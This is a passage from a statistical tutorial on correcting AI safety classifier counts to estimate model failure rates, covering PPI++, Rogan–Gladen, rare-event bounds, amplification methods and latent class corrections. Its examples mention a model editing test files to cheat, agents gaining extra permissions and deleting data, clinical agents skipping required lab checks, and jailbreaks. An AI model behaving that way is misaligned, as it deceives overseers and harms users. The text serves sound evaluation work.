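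PPI++ gives a slightly smaller margin than the human labels alone, an improvement equivalent to adding about 1,700 labels. Running the classifier on millions more transcripts would still leave the margin at ±0.33, because the share of the variance that PPI++ can remove is at most the squared correlation between the classifier's labels and the human ones, which is 0.27 here. Halving the margin obtained from the human labels alone would require a squared correlation of 0.75, which at 80% sensitivity means a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

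Choosing which transcripts people label makes more difference than choosing a formula, as the last row of the table shows.

### Why PPI++ is the best use of a random sample

Chen and colleagues asked how small the estimate's variance can be when people label a random subset of outputs and the classifier labels all of them. The large set gives a precise estimate of the share flagged, and the labelled sample gives estimates of how often flagged and unflagged outputs are failures. The most efficient estimator replaces each flag or non-flag with the corresponding failure probability and averages the results. In the example, a flag counts as 0.352 of a failure and a non-flag as 0.004, whereas PPI in effect counts them as 1 and 0.

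PPI++ has only one number to tune, but for yes-or-no labels it matches the efficient estimator in large samples, because the classifier's label takes only two values and a straight line can always pass through two points. λ estimates the slope of that line, which is precision minus the failure rate among unflagged outputs. The efficient estimator is also the two-stratum estimator applied to a random sample. Both PPI++ and the efficient estimator have a margin of about 0.335 points here, rounded to ±0.34 in the earlier discussion and ±0.33 in the table.

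Unlike a binary label, a rating from 1 to 5 may not have a linear relationship with the failure rate. In a simulation with three rating levels, Chen and colleagues found that when the average outcome did not rise evenly across levels, PPI++ gave wider intervals than a method that estimated the average separately at each level. An evaluator whose judge rates harm on a scale should therefore estimate the failure rate separately at each rating.

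Chen and colleagues also prove that, with large samples, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the classifier is perfect. The best λ, which minimizes the variance, is never above 1, and the variance rises steadily beyond it. PPI uses λ = 1, while Rogan–Gladen uses a larger value, 1/J, so its variance is higher.

Their simulations used 2,000 outputs, of which people labelled 20, 100 or 200 on average. Prevalence ranged from 10% to 90%, and sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than PPI's. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

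Those ratios overstate the classifier's usefulness because the comparison omits the estimate from labels alone. At a prevalence of 50%, Chen and colleagues' variance formula implies that PPI++ narrows the labels-only interval by only about 2% when the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, and by about 19% when both are 80%.

The same omission matters in their test on Chatbot Arena votes, where Rogan–Gladen's intervals spanned most of the possible range. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 points wide, and PPI gave 35 to 44. The textbook interval from the human labels alone is about 24 to 26 points wide, given 41 to 49 labels per comparison and true win rates close to 50%, so the judges apparently added no precision.

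### When there are few labels

When few outputs have human labels, PPI++ can give a worse estimate of the prevalence than those labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens when the classifier's labels correlate only weakly with people's. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels as the prevalence, and the error in λ then adds more error to the estimate than the classifier's labels remove. Angelopoulos and colleagues wrote that PPI++ intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but that guarantee applies to large labelled samples, in which λ is known almost exactly.

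For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 102. For yes-or-no labels, the threshold depends on the flagged share, the precision and the failure rate among unflagged outputs. In one illustration, Mani and colleagues tried a range of plausible values for these three quantities. PPI++ was the best method across the whole range with 50 labels, but no single method was with 20.

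The running example has a correlation of 0.52 and 5,000 labels, so PPI++ is safe there. With only 200 random labels, the sample would contain about nine flagged transcripts, about three of them failures. The estimated λ would depend mostly on the precision among those nine and could easily fall anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6.

Mani and colleagues found a second problem in the usual way of running PPI++, which uses every label both to choose λ and to estimate prevalence. The chosen λ minimizes the estimated variance in that particular sample, so the reported interval tends to be too narrow, and the estimate is slightly biased. An evaluator can avoid this by splitting the labels into two halves, using each half to set λ for the other, and averaging the two estimates. Each λ is then chosen from half as many labels, which is a disadvantage.

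Xu and Sun (2026) say in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* that the gains from PPI++ are often small in practice, and they attribute this to using a single weight. A classifier may be reliable on some outputs and misleading on others, and these effects can cancel out in the overall correlation. Their method uses the classifier only where it helps. A simpler remedy is to divide the outputs into groups, such as short and long transcripts, and give each group its own weight λ.

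*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) tested this kind of grouping on R-Judge, a benchmark for judging whether AI agents behaved safely. The raw judge was off by about 13 points. Three corrected methods gave valid 90% intervals that were 16% to 20% narrower than those from labels alone, and PPI++ with the records grouped by application domain gave the narrowest. Getting a 20% reduction from labels alone would take about 56% more labels.

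### When the labels are old

Each correction method assumes that some quantity measured on the labelled sample stays constant, but the methods differ in which quantity. Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen, despite its higher variance, because it still works when the true failure rate changes after labelling.

Suppose the evaluator labelled 5,000 random transcripts when prevalence was 2%. The developer then retrains the model, and prevalence falls to 1% while the classifier's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The classifier now flags 3.77% of 100,000 new transcripts, and the evaluator uses the old labels to correct the count.

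| Method | What must stay constant | Estimate (truth: 1%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | Prevalence | 2.00% | ±0.39 |
| Old precision and failure rate among the unflagged | Both of those rates | 1.73% | ±0.30 |
| PPI | Average gap between classifier and human labels | 1.23% | ±0.52 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 1.00% | ±0.64 |

PPI subtracts the old gap of 2.54 points, but the gap is now 2.77 points because the classifier has slightly more harmless transcripts to flag wrongly and half as many failures to miss. The second row assumes that 35% of flags are still genuine, but that share has fallen to 21%. PPI++ with the old λ gives nearly the same estimate as the second row, 1.74%. The method that was most precise with fresh labels now gives a narrow interval that excludes the true failure rate.

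Despite its bias, PPI is almost as accurate as Rogan–Gladen here. Its typical error, counting both bias and chance, is 0.35 points, compared with 0.33 for Rogan–Gladen. A larger labelled sample would shrink the margin of error but not the bias, so the bias would matter more.

The shift was larger in Lee and colleagues' simulations, where true accuracy in the test data was 50%. When accuracy in the labelled set was 25%, their settings imply that PPI would estimate 40% and the old conditional rates would give about 32%. The uncorrected score would be 60%, so PPI would be as far off as no correction, and the conditional rates would be further off.

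Real data with a changed base rate show a similar split. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) estimated the share of plankton in images whose mix changed between 2013 and 2014. PPI gave a different answer from the other methods, which nearly agreed with one another. Their agreement is limited evidence that they are right, because they all correct for the changed base rate by assuming that the images within each class look the same as before.

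Rogan–Gladen also depends on an assumption of this kind, that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both data sets. Lee and colleagues justify it by pointing out that evaluators use the same judge and instructions on both, but the outputs can still differ. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* points out that some jailbreaks make models produce confused text that judges wrongly flag, so error rates can depend on the attack.

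Sometimes the old precision is the right figure to carry over. Suppose the classifier flags every transcript in which the model edits a test file, and 35% of those edits are cheating. If new tasks give the model fewer reasons to edit test files, but the same share of edits are cheating, precision stays at 35%. If the failure rate among unflagged transcripts also stays the same, a flagged share of 3.77% means that prevalence is 1.73%, and the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 1% is much too low.

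The two situations are hard to tell apart from the classifier's error rates. In the second, specificity has risen from 97.0% to 97.5% and sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 77%. Few evaluators know their classifier's specificity on new data to within half a point, and counting the flags doesn't help, since both situations produce the same number.

Labeling 200 randomly chosen new flags is enough to distinguish whether the classifier's error rates or its precision has stayed constant. About 42 of the flags should be genuine if the error rates have stayed constant, and about 70 if precision has. These labels don't show whether the classifier now misses more failures, which would require labels on unflagged transcripts as well.

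A full random sample of the new transcripts removes the dispute. The flagged share in the sample differs from the overall flagged share only by chance, so the term that λ multiplies is zero on average. Every value of λ therefore gives the right answer on average, and the choice of λ affects only the margin. Chen and colleagues assume this kind of sample and leave changes in prevalence to later work, so their results are compatible with Lee and colleagues'.

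### Which method to use

The choice depends mainly on where the labelled outputs came from:

1. If they are a fresh random sample of the outputs being counted, use PPI++ or the equivalent two-stratum estimator. If labelling has not started, sample flagged and unflagged outputs at different known rates and use the two-stratum estimator. With only a few dozen labels, or a classifier that barely separates failures from other outputs, report the labels alone.
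2. If they are an old random sample, use Rogan–Gladen, but first label 100 or 200 new flags and compare their precision with what the old error rates predict. If the two disagree, or if there is reason to think that the classifier now misses more failures, label a fresh random sample.
3. If they are a test set enriched with failures, use Rogan–Gladen, provided that the failures and non-failures resemble those in the new data.

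Using the wrong formula does the most damage in the third case. Suppose the labelled set is 500 failures and 500 non-failures, and the classifier flags 415 of the 1,000, an undercount of 8.5 points. PPI would add those 8.5 points to the example's flagged share, raising it from 4.54% to about 13%. An enriched set can be treated as the first case if it was drawn from the outputs being counted, each output's chance of selection is known, and each label is weighted by the inverse of that chance.

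Rogan–Gladen also needs enough labels of both failures and non-failures. When *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* applied it to a film catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the raw rates as its main result.

An evaluator who recalculates the rate as new labels arrive cannot rely on ordinary 95% intervals, because they assume a single look at the data and each further look gives another chance for an interval to miss the true rate. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) provides a version of PPI whose intervals remain valid however often the evaluator checks them.

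## Rare failures and evaluations with no flags

Evaluators often look for failures much rarer than 2%. Suppose the model in the running example fails on 0.1% of its transcripts, or 100 in 100,000. The classifier then flags 80 failures and 2,997 harmless transcripts, so about 97% of the flags are wrong. In total, the classifier flags 3.08% of all transcripts, barely more than the 3% expected from a model that never fails.

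### Telling 0.1% from zero

The two models differ by 77 flags in 100,000 transcripts, while the standard deviation of the count is about 54. Running more transcripts would reduce this noise but would not correct an error in the measured specificity. If the true specificity were 96.92% instead of 97%, a model that never failed would also have 3.08% of its transcripts flagged.

The evaluator therefore has to know the specificity to well within 0.077 percentage points. A standard error of 0.02 points is about right, since it adds a margin of only ±0.05 points to the corrected rate. The number of labelled non-failures this takes is

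specificity × (1 − specificity) / standard error² = 0.97 × 0.03 / 0.0002² ≈ 730,000.

An evaluator who could label that many transcripts would not need the classifier, because labelling about 15,000 randomly chosen transcripts gives the same ±0.05 margin without it. Even a classifier with a specificity of 99.9% would need about 25,000 labelled non-failures, though the evaluator could reuse those labels for other models if the classifier's error rates were the same on them.

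Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts that limit into a limit on the flagged share, using the same straight line as before (false-positive rate + J × limit). A failure limit of 0.1% becomes a flagged share of 3.077%, which is 0.077 points above the share expected with no failures. But with 5,000 labelled non-failures, the false-positive rate has a margin of ±0.47 points, about six times that difference.

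### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The best-known dispute about this problem concerned COVID-19. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the virus, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample by sex, ethnicity and zip code to match the county, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That implied 50 to 85 times as many infections as the official count, and a fatality rate of 0.12% to 0.2% among infected people. Earlier fatality estimates from areas with outbreaks were 0.5% to 1%.

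Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the unweighted counts in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*. In earlier trials, the test had been negative for 399 of 401 samples known to lack antibodies and positive for 103 of 122 known to have them. These figures give a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 1.2%. But two false positives in 401 are compatible with a false-positive rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, and a rate of 1.5% would account for all 50 positives.

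Gelman and Carpenter gave prevalence, sensitivity and specificity uniform priors, so every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible at the start. The 95% interval for prevalence was 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) reran the model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got a lower end of 0.09%, a difference that is probably simulation noise. The survey data did not show that infections were common, but they did not rule out the original claims either.

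Bendavid and colleagues' revised report used 13 specificity studies instead of two, with 16 false positives among 3,324 samples. The studies' results varied. One had no false positives in 1,102 samples, while another had two in 31. Pooling them assumes that all 13 shared a single false-positive rate and that this rate also applied in Santa Clara. A safety evaluator makes the same assumption when pooling a classifier's error rates over several benchmarks and applying them to a new one.

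### What a prior adds and what it hides

Gelman and Carpenter instead used a hierarchical model, in which each study, including the survey itself, has its own sensitivity and specificity drawn from a common distribution. The model needs a prior for how much these rates vary between studies, and the resulting estimate depended heavily on that prior.

With a weak prior, the 95% interval for prevalence in Santa Clara was 0 to 16%, even though only 1.5% of people had tested positive. The upper end was high because the test's sensitivity was uncertain. Only three studies had measured it, at 92%, 73% and 71%, which is too few to show how much sensitivity varies between studies, so the model allowed for a sensitivity as low as 6.5% in Santa Clara. With the same data, a stronger prior, under which sensitivity usually differs by only a few percentage points between studies, narrowed the interval to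 0.1% to 2.1%.

The stronger prior added knowledge, since nobody believed that the test missed more than nine in ten infections. But someone who sees only the interval of 0.1% to 2.1% can't tell how much of its precision came from the prior. Gelman and Carpenter reply that every analysis makes an assumption of this kind, and that pooling the studies amounts to a prior under which error rates never vary between studies. That is a good reason to state the prior and show the results under others, but it does not make the narrower interval right.

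Gelman and Vehtari's notebook includes a check that slightly strengthens or weakens one part of the model and measures how far the result moves. In the hierarchical model with the weak prior, the estimated prevalence was about eight times as sensitive to the priors on typical error rates as to the survey's own 3,330 tests.

The same thing can easily happen in a safety evaluation. If the classifier flags 3.08% of 100,000 transcripts and people have labelled 5,000 non-failures, the corrected failure rate is 0.1% ± 0.63 points. An evaluator whose prior puts nearly all its weight below 0.1% would report an interval below 0.1%, but could have reported almost the same interval before running the model. Printing the prior's interval next to the final one would show how little the data changed it.

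Limits on the classifier's error rates have a similar effect. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) constrains a judge's true- and false-positive rates when estimating a failure rate. This reduced the variance, especially when labels were scarce, but added a small bias, which could be larger if the constraints were wrong.

### When the classifier flags nothing

Even if a strict classifier flags no outputs, the failure rate could still be above zero. If none of n independent runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is very close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

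The rule of three assumes that every failure is visible. A run produces a true flag with probability sensitivity × p, so with a classifier the bound becomes

upper bound = 3 / (number of runs × sensitivity).

| Sensitivity | Upper bound after 10,000 runs with no flags | Runs with no flags for a bound of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 60,000 |
| 30% | 0.1% | 100,000 |
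| 10% | 0.3% | 300,000 |

The bound doesn't require a value for specificity, because false flags would only make a result of zero less likely. But the evaluator must measure sensitivity at the setting that produced the zero. The classifier in the running example would flag about 300 of 10,000 harmless runs, so a classifier that flags none must be much stricter, and it probably misses more than 20% of failures.

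Sensitivity is also uncertain. Suppose the classifier caught 16 of 20 known failures. Its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%. A cautious evaluator can use the lower end of that interval, allowing a 2.5% chance of error there and another 2.5% for the zero count. The allowance for the zero count changes the 3 in the formula to 3.69. After 10,000 runs with no flags, the bound is 3.69 / (10,000 × 0.563), or 0.066%, instead of the 0.0375% that a known sensitivity of 80% would give.

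The known failures also have to resemble the ones that might occur. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the runs of AI agents doing clinical tasks. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults overall, but accepted all 38 runs in which the planted fault was the removal of a required laboratory check. A clean result from the grader therefore sets no useful bound on how often that fault occurs. The fault also occurred in unmodified runs. Among 587 that the grader had accepted, a rule-based checker found nine (1.5%) in which the agent was right not to place an order but had not looked up the laboratory result that justified the decision.

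The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 10,000 runs consist of 100 prompts with 100 runs each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the evaluator has effectively tested only 100 cases. Up to 3% of similar prompts could then cause failures, even if the classifier has perfect sensitivity.

Slightly rewording a request can greatly change how often a model fails. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

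Kaur asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model fails on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts. With a perfect classifier, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one. This is weak evidence, since a ratio of 1 would be no evidence. With a sensitivity of 50%, the ratio would be 0.88. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, 458 clean prompts would be enough for a ratio of 0.1 with a perfect classifier.

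### Checking the flags again

Running a second, stricter check on the flagged outputs and counting only those that both checks flag can lower the false-positive floor. Suppose the second check confirms 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it keeps 72 of the 80 true flags and about 60 of the 2,997 false ones. The combined false-positive rate is 0.06% instead of 3%, and estimating it with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 15,000 labelled non-failures instead of 730,000.

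The second check lowers sensitivity from 80% to 72%, because it rejects some real failures and cannot recover the 20 that the classifier missed. The gain also depends on the two checks making different mistakes. If the second check were a similar language model that repeated half of the first one's false flags, the false-positive rate would fall only to 1.5%. An evaluator should therefore measure the second check's error rates on flagged outputs rather than ordinary ones.

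Gelman and Carpenter also suggest retesting positives in antibody surveys. In Santa Clara, this would have taken only 50 more tests, and a sufficiently different test could have shown whether most of the positives were false.

Counting an output as a failure if either of two checks flags it can catch more failures than either check alone. In the clinical study, the rule-based checker caught 71% of the planted faults and a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, while together they caught 97%. This gives a tighter upper bound on the failure rate when neither check flags anything, but false positives from either check also count as failures.

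If people do the second check, they can remove nearly all the false flags, and missed failures become the main source of uncertainty. Suppose they read all 3,077 flagged transcripts and confirm 80 failures, then find no failures in 1,923 randomly chosen unflagged ones. The two-stratum estimate is 0.08%. By the rule of three, up to 0.16% of the unflagged transcripts could be failures, so the upper bound on prevalence is about 0.23%.

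Labelling by score helps people find the misses but doesn't necessarily lower this bound. Suppose 15 of the 20 misses are among the 4,923 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores. People who read 1,000 of those would find about three misses. If they use their remaining 923 labels on the other 92,000 transcripts and find no failures, they can conclude only that this group contains fewer than about 300. Lowering that limit requires either more labels from the group or evidence that failures rarely get low scores.

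### Making failures more frequent

When a model fails once in 100,000 runs, there may be no failures to label. Rare-event methods alter the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the alteration. One of them is importance sampling, applied here to generating outputs instead of choosing which ones to label. The altered model writes the outputs, and each one counts in proportion to

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

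If the alteration makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these weights over all sampled outputs, counting non-failures as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate.

Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to models' internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

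Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead retrain the model's weights. Each training step rewards outputs that seem closer to the failure and penalises straying from the original model, with a penalty that adapts during training. They tested 319 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 outputs to get within a factor of ten of the truth 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling would need about 92 million. When training is included, the method was about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

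The compute needed for training makes the method inefficient for more common events. In a test where GPT-2 had to produce three words in order, the method used more compute than ordinary sampling when the probability was one in 10,000, and began to use less at about one in 33,000.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, measure how safety fine-tuning changed a model's next-word probabilities, then push the probabilities in the opposite direction until failures become common. They use a label-free scan to choose how far to push. In their main example, they had fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking timing information, and they counted an ordinary equality test as a failure. The amplified model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs.

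The method then extrapolates back to the original model, assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly with amplification. It estimates the slope from how much a small increase in amplification changes the probability of each sampled failure, so it needs only one labelled batch. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates down to a few in 100,000.

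Importance sampling on the same batch does not rely on the straight-line fit, but it can only count kinds of failure that the amplified model produces. For one coding task, none of the original model's failures had appeared under amplification. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the rate found by direct counting, while extrapolation was 31% too high. Extrapolation also had large errors, including one estimate that was five times too high and another that was 12% of the directly counted rate.

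Both new methods were tested on failures that a program can identify. Yang and colleagues mostly used the presence of a particular word or part of a word, and Reichherzer and colleagues used a code parser or executable tests. Yang and colleagues' training signal can be looser than the definition of failure. For example, the signal could reward any delete command when the goal is to find runs in which an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data. Harmless deletions would waste samples but wouldn't bias the estimate. However, the signal must cover every important way the failure can happen, and the final label must still be correct.

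Angell and colleagues use language-model judges and acknowledge that these judges make mistakes. With such a judge, importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, not how often those outputs are failures. The classifier in the running example would still flag about 3% of outputs, no matter how rare failures were.

A single false flag can make the estimate far too high. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 outputs and the altered one fails half the time. The average failure then has a weight of 0.0002, while the average harmless output has a weight of 2. In a batch of 500, the roughly 250 failures together give the correct estimate of 0.01%, but one false flag with a weight of 2 would add 0.4 percentage points. Missed failures distort the estimate less. If the judge missed half of them at random, the estimate would be half the true rate.

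Extrapolation is also sensitive to false flags, because they distort the slope. Suppose the example's classifier labelled an amplified batch in which 12.1% of runs were failures, while the true rate being estimated was 0.01%. Even if the line was perfectly straight and the classifier's errors were random within each class, the estimate would be about 0.057%, almost six times the true rate.

Amplification makes human labelling practical, since people can read 1,024 runs but not several hundred thousand. With importance sampling, they should recheck the flags with the largest weights first. These methods need access to the model's internals or full next-word probabilities, and ALE needs that access for the model both before and after fine-tuning. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts can't use these methods.

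## Comparing failure rates between models, versions or conditions

Most people who look up a failure rate want to compare it with another one. A developer wants to know whether a new version of a model fails less often than the old one, and an evaluator may want to know whether a model fails more often with web access. An evaluator may also start from known failures and ask how they differ from other transcripts, for example whether they come from longer conversations.

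All these analyses relate a hidden class (failure or non-failure) to an observed variable. Latent class analysis has a large literature on how to do this. In its classify-analyze shortcut, the analyst fits the classes, assigns each case to one, and then analyses the assignments. An evaluator who compares flag counts takes the same shortcut, treating the classifier's flag as the assigned class.

### How assigned labels distort a comparison

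Suppose an evaluator collects 100,000 transcripts in each of two conditions, and the model fails in 4% of them with web access and 1% without it. With the running example's sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 97%, the classifier flags 6.08% of transcripts with web access and 3.77% without it. The difference shrinks from 3 percentage points to 2.31, and the ratio between the two rates falls from 4 to about 1.6.

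The distortion is worse when the evaluator asks how failures differ from other transcripts. In the original 100,000 transcripts, 2% are failures. If failures last 30 turns on average and the others 20, the flagged group averages only 23.5 turns, because just 35.2% of flagged transcripts are failures. The unflagged group averages 20.04 turns, so the measured gap is about 3.5 turns instead of the true 10.

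The shrinkage factor here is precision minus the failure rate among unflagged transcripts, or 0.35, whereas in the comparison of conditions it was J, or 0.77. The factor here also changes with prevalence. If 20% of transcripts were failures, the same 10-turn gap would appear as 8.2 turns. An evaluator comparing two models could therefore conclude that length matters much more for one, even though the true gap was the same for both.

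Annabel Bolck, Marcel Croon and Jacques Hagenaars showed in 2004 that the uncorrected procedure understates the relationship between a class and an outcome. Each assigned group contains members of the other classes, so the groups look more alike than the true classes are. Morin, Legault and colleagues (2023) give this explanation in *StepMix*, a paper on a free software package for latent class models.

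The usual rule assigns each case to its most likely class. In the running example, it would assign every transcript to the harmless class, because even a flagged transcript is more likely to be harmless than not. The evaluator can use the classifier's flag as the assignment instead, because the corrections below work with any assignment rule that carries some information, as long as its error rates are known.

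### Reweighting the transcripts

Bolck, Croon and Hagenaars also proposed a correction, now called BCH after their initials, which Jeroen Vermunt improved in 2010. It starts from the error matrix, as in the correction for more than two classes:

| True class | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-failure | 97% | 3% |
| Failure | 20% | 80% |

Inverting this matrix gives every transcript two weights, one for each class:

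| Transcript | Weight as a failure | Weight as a non-failure |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | specificity / J = 1.26 | −(1 − sensitivity) / J = −0.26 |
| Not flagged | −(1 − specificity) / J = −0.04 | sensitivity / J = 1.04 |

The weights give the right totals, even though no single transcript is 1.26 failures. In the running example, the 4,540 flagged transcripts add about 5,719 failures and the 95,460 unflagged ones subtract about 3,719, leaving 2,000.

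With two classes and a grouping variable, BCH is the Rogan–Gladen estimator applied within each group. If f is the flagged share in a group, the average failure weight there is

[f × specificity − (1 − f) × (1 − specificity)] / J.

If we multiply out the second product, the two terms that contain f × specificity cancel, leaving (f + specificity − 1) / J, the Rogan–Gladen formula. It gives 4% and 1% for the two conditions above.

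The weights are more flexible than the formula because the evaluator can use them in other calculations. To find the average length of failures, the evaluator multiplies each transcript's length by its failure weight, adds up the results and divides by the sum of the failure weights. In the example, this gives 30 turns for failures, and the same calculation with the non-failure weights gives 20, which recovers the full 10-turn gap. However, some weights are negative, so small groups can produce impossible results, such as a negative number of failures.

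### Fitting the hidden class directly

Vermunt's 2010 paper also introduced a maximum-likelihood version of the third step, usually called ML. It treats the flag as an imperfect indicator with known error rates and finds the failure rates that make the observed flags most probable. When the only data are flags and a grouping variable, this is the same as running the Saerens method described earlier separately in each condition, and it also gives 4% and 1%. The estimated rates never fall below zero. The evaluator can also replace the grouping variable with a regression on several features.

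When the question is about length, ML also uses each transcript's length to estimate the probability that it is a failure. Suppose lengths are normally distributed in each class, with a standard deviation of 10 turns. A flagged transcript of 40 turns then has a 71% chance of being a failure, and one of 10 turns has an 11% chance. Using length makes the estimate more precise if the lengths are normally distributed, but if a few harmless conversations run very long, ML may count them as failures. BCH doesn't assume a particular distribution of lengths.

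The two-step method, which Zsuzsa Bakk and Jouni Kuha studied in 2018, does not assign transcripts to classes. Its first step estimates how each indicator depends on the true class. Its second step adds the conditions or outcomes and fits the whole model with the first-step estimates held fixed. If the only indicator is one classifier's flag, this is the same calculation as ML. The methods differ when there are several indicators. With flags from three classifiers, a majority vote would assign a transcript with two flags and one with three flags to the same class, while the two-step method treats three flags as stronger evidence.

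Researchers can also estimate everything together, using the one-step method. This makes the fullest use of the data, but it lets the outcome influence what the classes mean. *Two-step estimation of latent trait models* (Kuha and Bakk, 2024) uses Ronald Burt's term for this, "interpretational confounding". If an evaluator fitted flags and length together, the data might split most neatly into long and short transcripts, and the "failure" class would shift towards long transcripts. Adding another feature could shift it again.

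Keeping the steps separate avoids this and saves work. In *An integration of decision trees into latent class modeling with covariates*, Lyrvall and Clouth (2026) used eight diagnoses to divide 4,546 American adults into classes with better and worse health. They then kept the class definitions fixed while comparing many subgroups by age, sex, exercise and smoking. The estimated share in worse health ranged from 10% of active people under 60 to 85% of inactive women aged 60 or over. These percentages would not be comparable if the definitions had changed between subgroups.

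Error rates are estimates whether they come from the fitted model, as they usually do in latent class studies, or from an evaluator's human-labelled sample. Di Mari, Bakk and colleagues (2023) warn in *A two-step estimator for multilevel latent class analysis with covariates* that treating first-step estimates as known makes the standard errors too small. Suppose the evaluator comparing 4% and 1% measured the error rates on 500 failures and 500 non-failures. The margin on the 3-point difference is ±0.29 points, but software that treated the error rates as exact would report ±0.25.

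### How well the corrections work

Morin and colleagues repeated simulations that Bakk and Kuha had designed. Each simulated person belonged to one of three classes and answered six yes-or-no questions. The task was to estimate the average outcome in one class, where the true average was 1. People gave the typical answer for their class 70% of the time in the hardest setting and 90% of the time in the easiest. The table gives the average estimate over 500 simulated data sets.

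| Method | 70% typical answers, 500 people | 70%, 2,000 people | 90%, 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected three-step | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| BCH | 0.62 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| ML | 0.86 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Two-step | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| One-step | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Quadrupling the sample removes most of the bias from the corrected methods but hardly improves the uncorrected one. The corrected methods probably perform poorly in the first column because they take their error rates from a model fitted to a few hundred weak answers. Results in that setting also depend on the software. In Bakk and Kuha's original run, which used a commercial program, the two-step and ML estimates averaged 0.68 and 0.64 instead of 0.81 and 0.86.

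A second set of simulations estimated the reverse relationship, how strongly a visible feature predicts class membership. The true coefficient was again 1. With 2,000 people and 70% typical answers, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.38, the three corrected estimates averaged about 0.9, and the one-step estimate averaged 1.00.

The one-step method does best in these simulations partly because the researchers generated the data from the same model they then fitted, and real data fit a model less closely. Morin and colleagues also analysed 3,029 respondents from American surveys of 1976 and 1977. They inferred three classes of parental social status from the parents' education and the father's job, then estimated the respondents' average family income in each class, in thousands of dollars.

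| Method | Low status | Middle status | High status | Middle minus low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected three-step | 27.4 | 35.9 | 43.7 | 8.5 (p < 0.001) |
| BCH | 26.7 | 36.8 | 44.7 | 10.1 (p < 0.001) |
| ML | 21.1 | 44.7 | 61.3 | 23.7 (p < 0.001) |
| Two-step | 25.3 | 38.4 | 50.7 | 13.2 (p = 0.12) |
| One-step | 20.3 | 26.1 | 67.9 | 5.8 (p = 0.13) |

The gap between the middle and low classes is four times as large with ML as with the one-step method, and it is not statistically significant with two of the five methods. Incomes are skewed, but the models used a normal distribution within each class. In the one-step fit, this mistake changed the classes themselves, as the high-status class grew from 7% of the sample to 18% and its parents became almost indistinguishable from middle-status parents in education and job prestige.

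Morin and colleagues trust BCH most here because it depends least on the shape of the distribution, and they describe the non-significant results as errors. Nobody knows the true incomes by class, so the data cannot confirm their judgment. Transcript length and the number of tool calls are likely to be as skewed as income, which is a reason for an evaluator to start with BCH for such outcomes. If BCH and ML give very different answers, the assumed distribution is probably wrong.

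Changes over time are harder to estimate than differences between groups. Suppose an evaluator runs the same prompts through an old and a new version of a model, and the same 2% of prompts cause failures in both. If the classifier's errors are independent between versions, only 30% of the prompts flagged the first time are flagged again. The evaluator would conclude that the new version fixed 70% of the failures and introduced failures on 3.3% of the other prompts, although the same prompts fail in both versions. The correction has to allow for errors in both rounds of labels.

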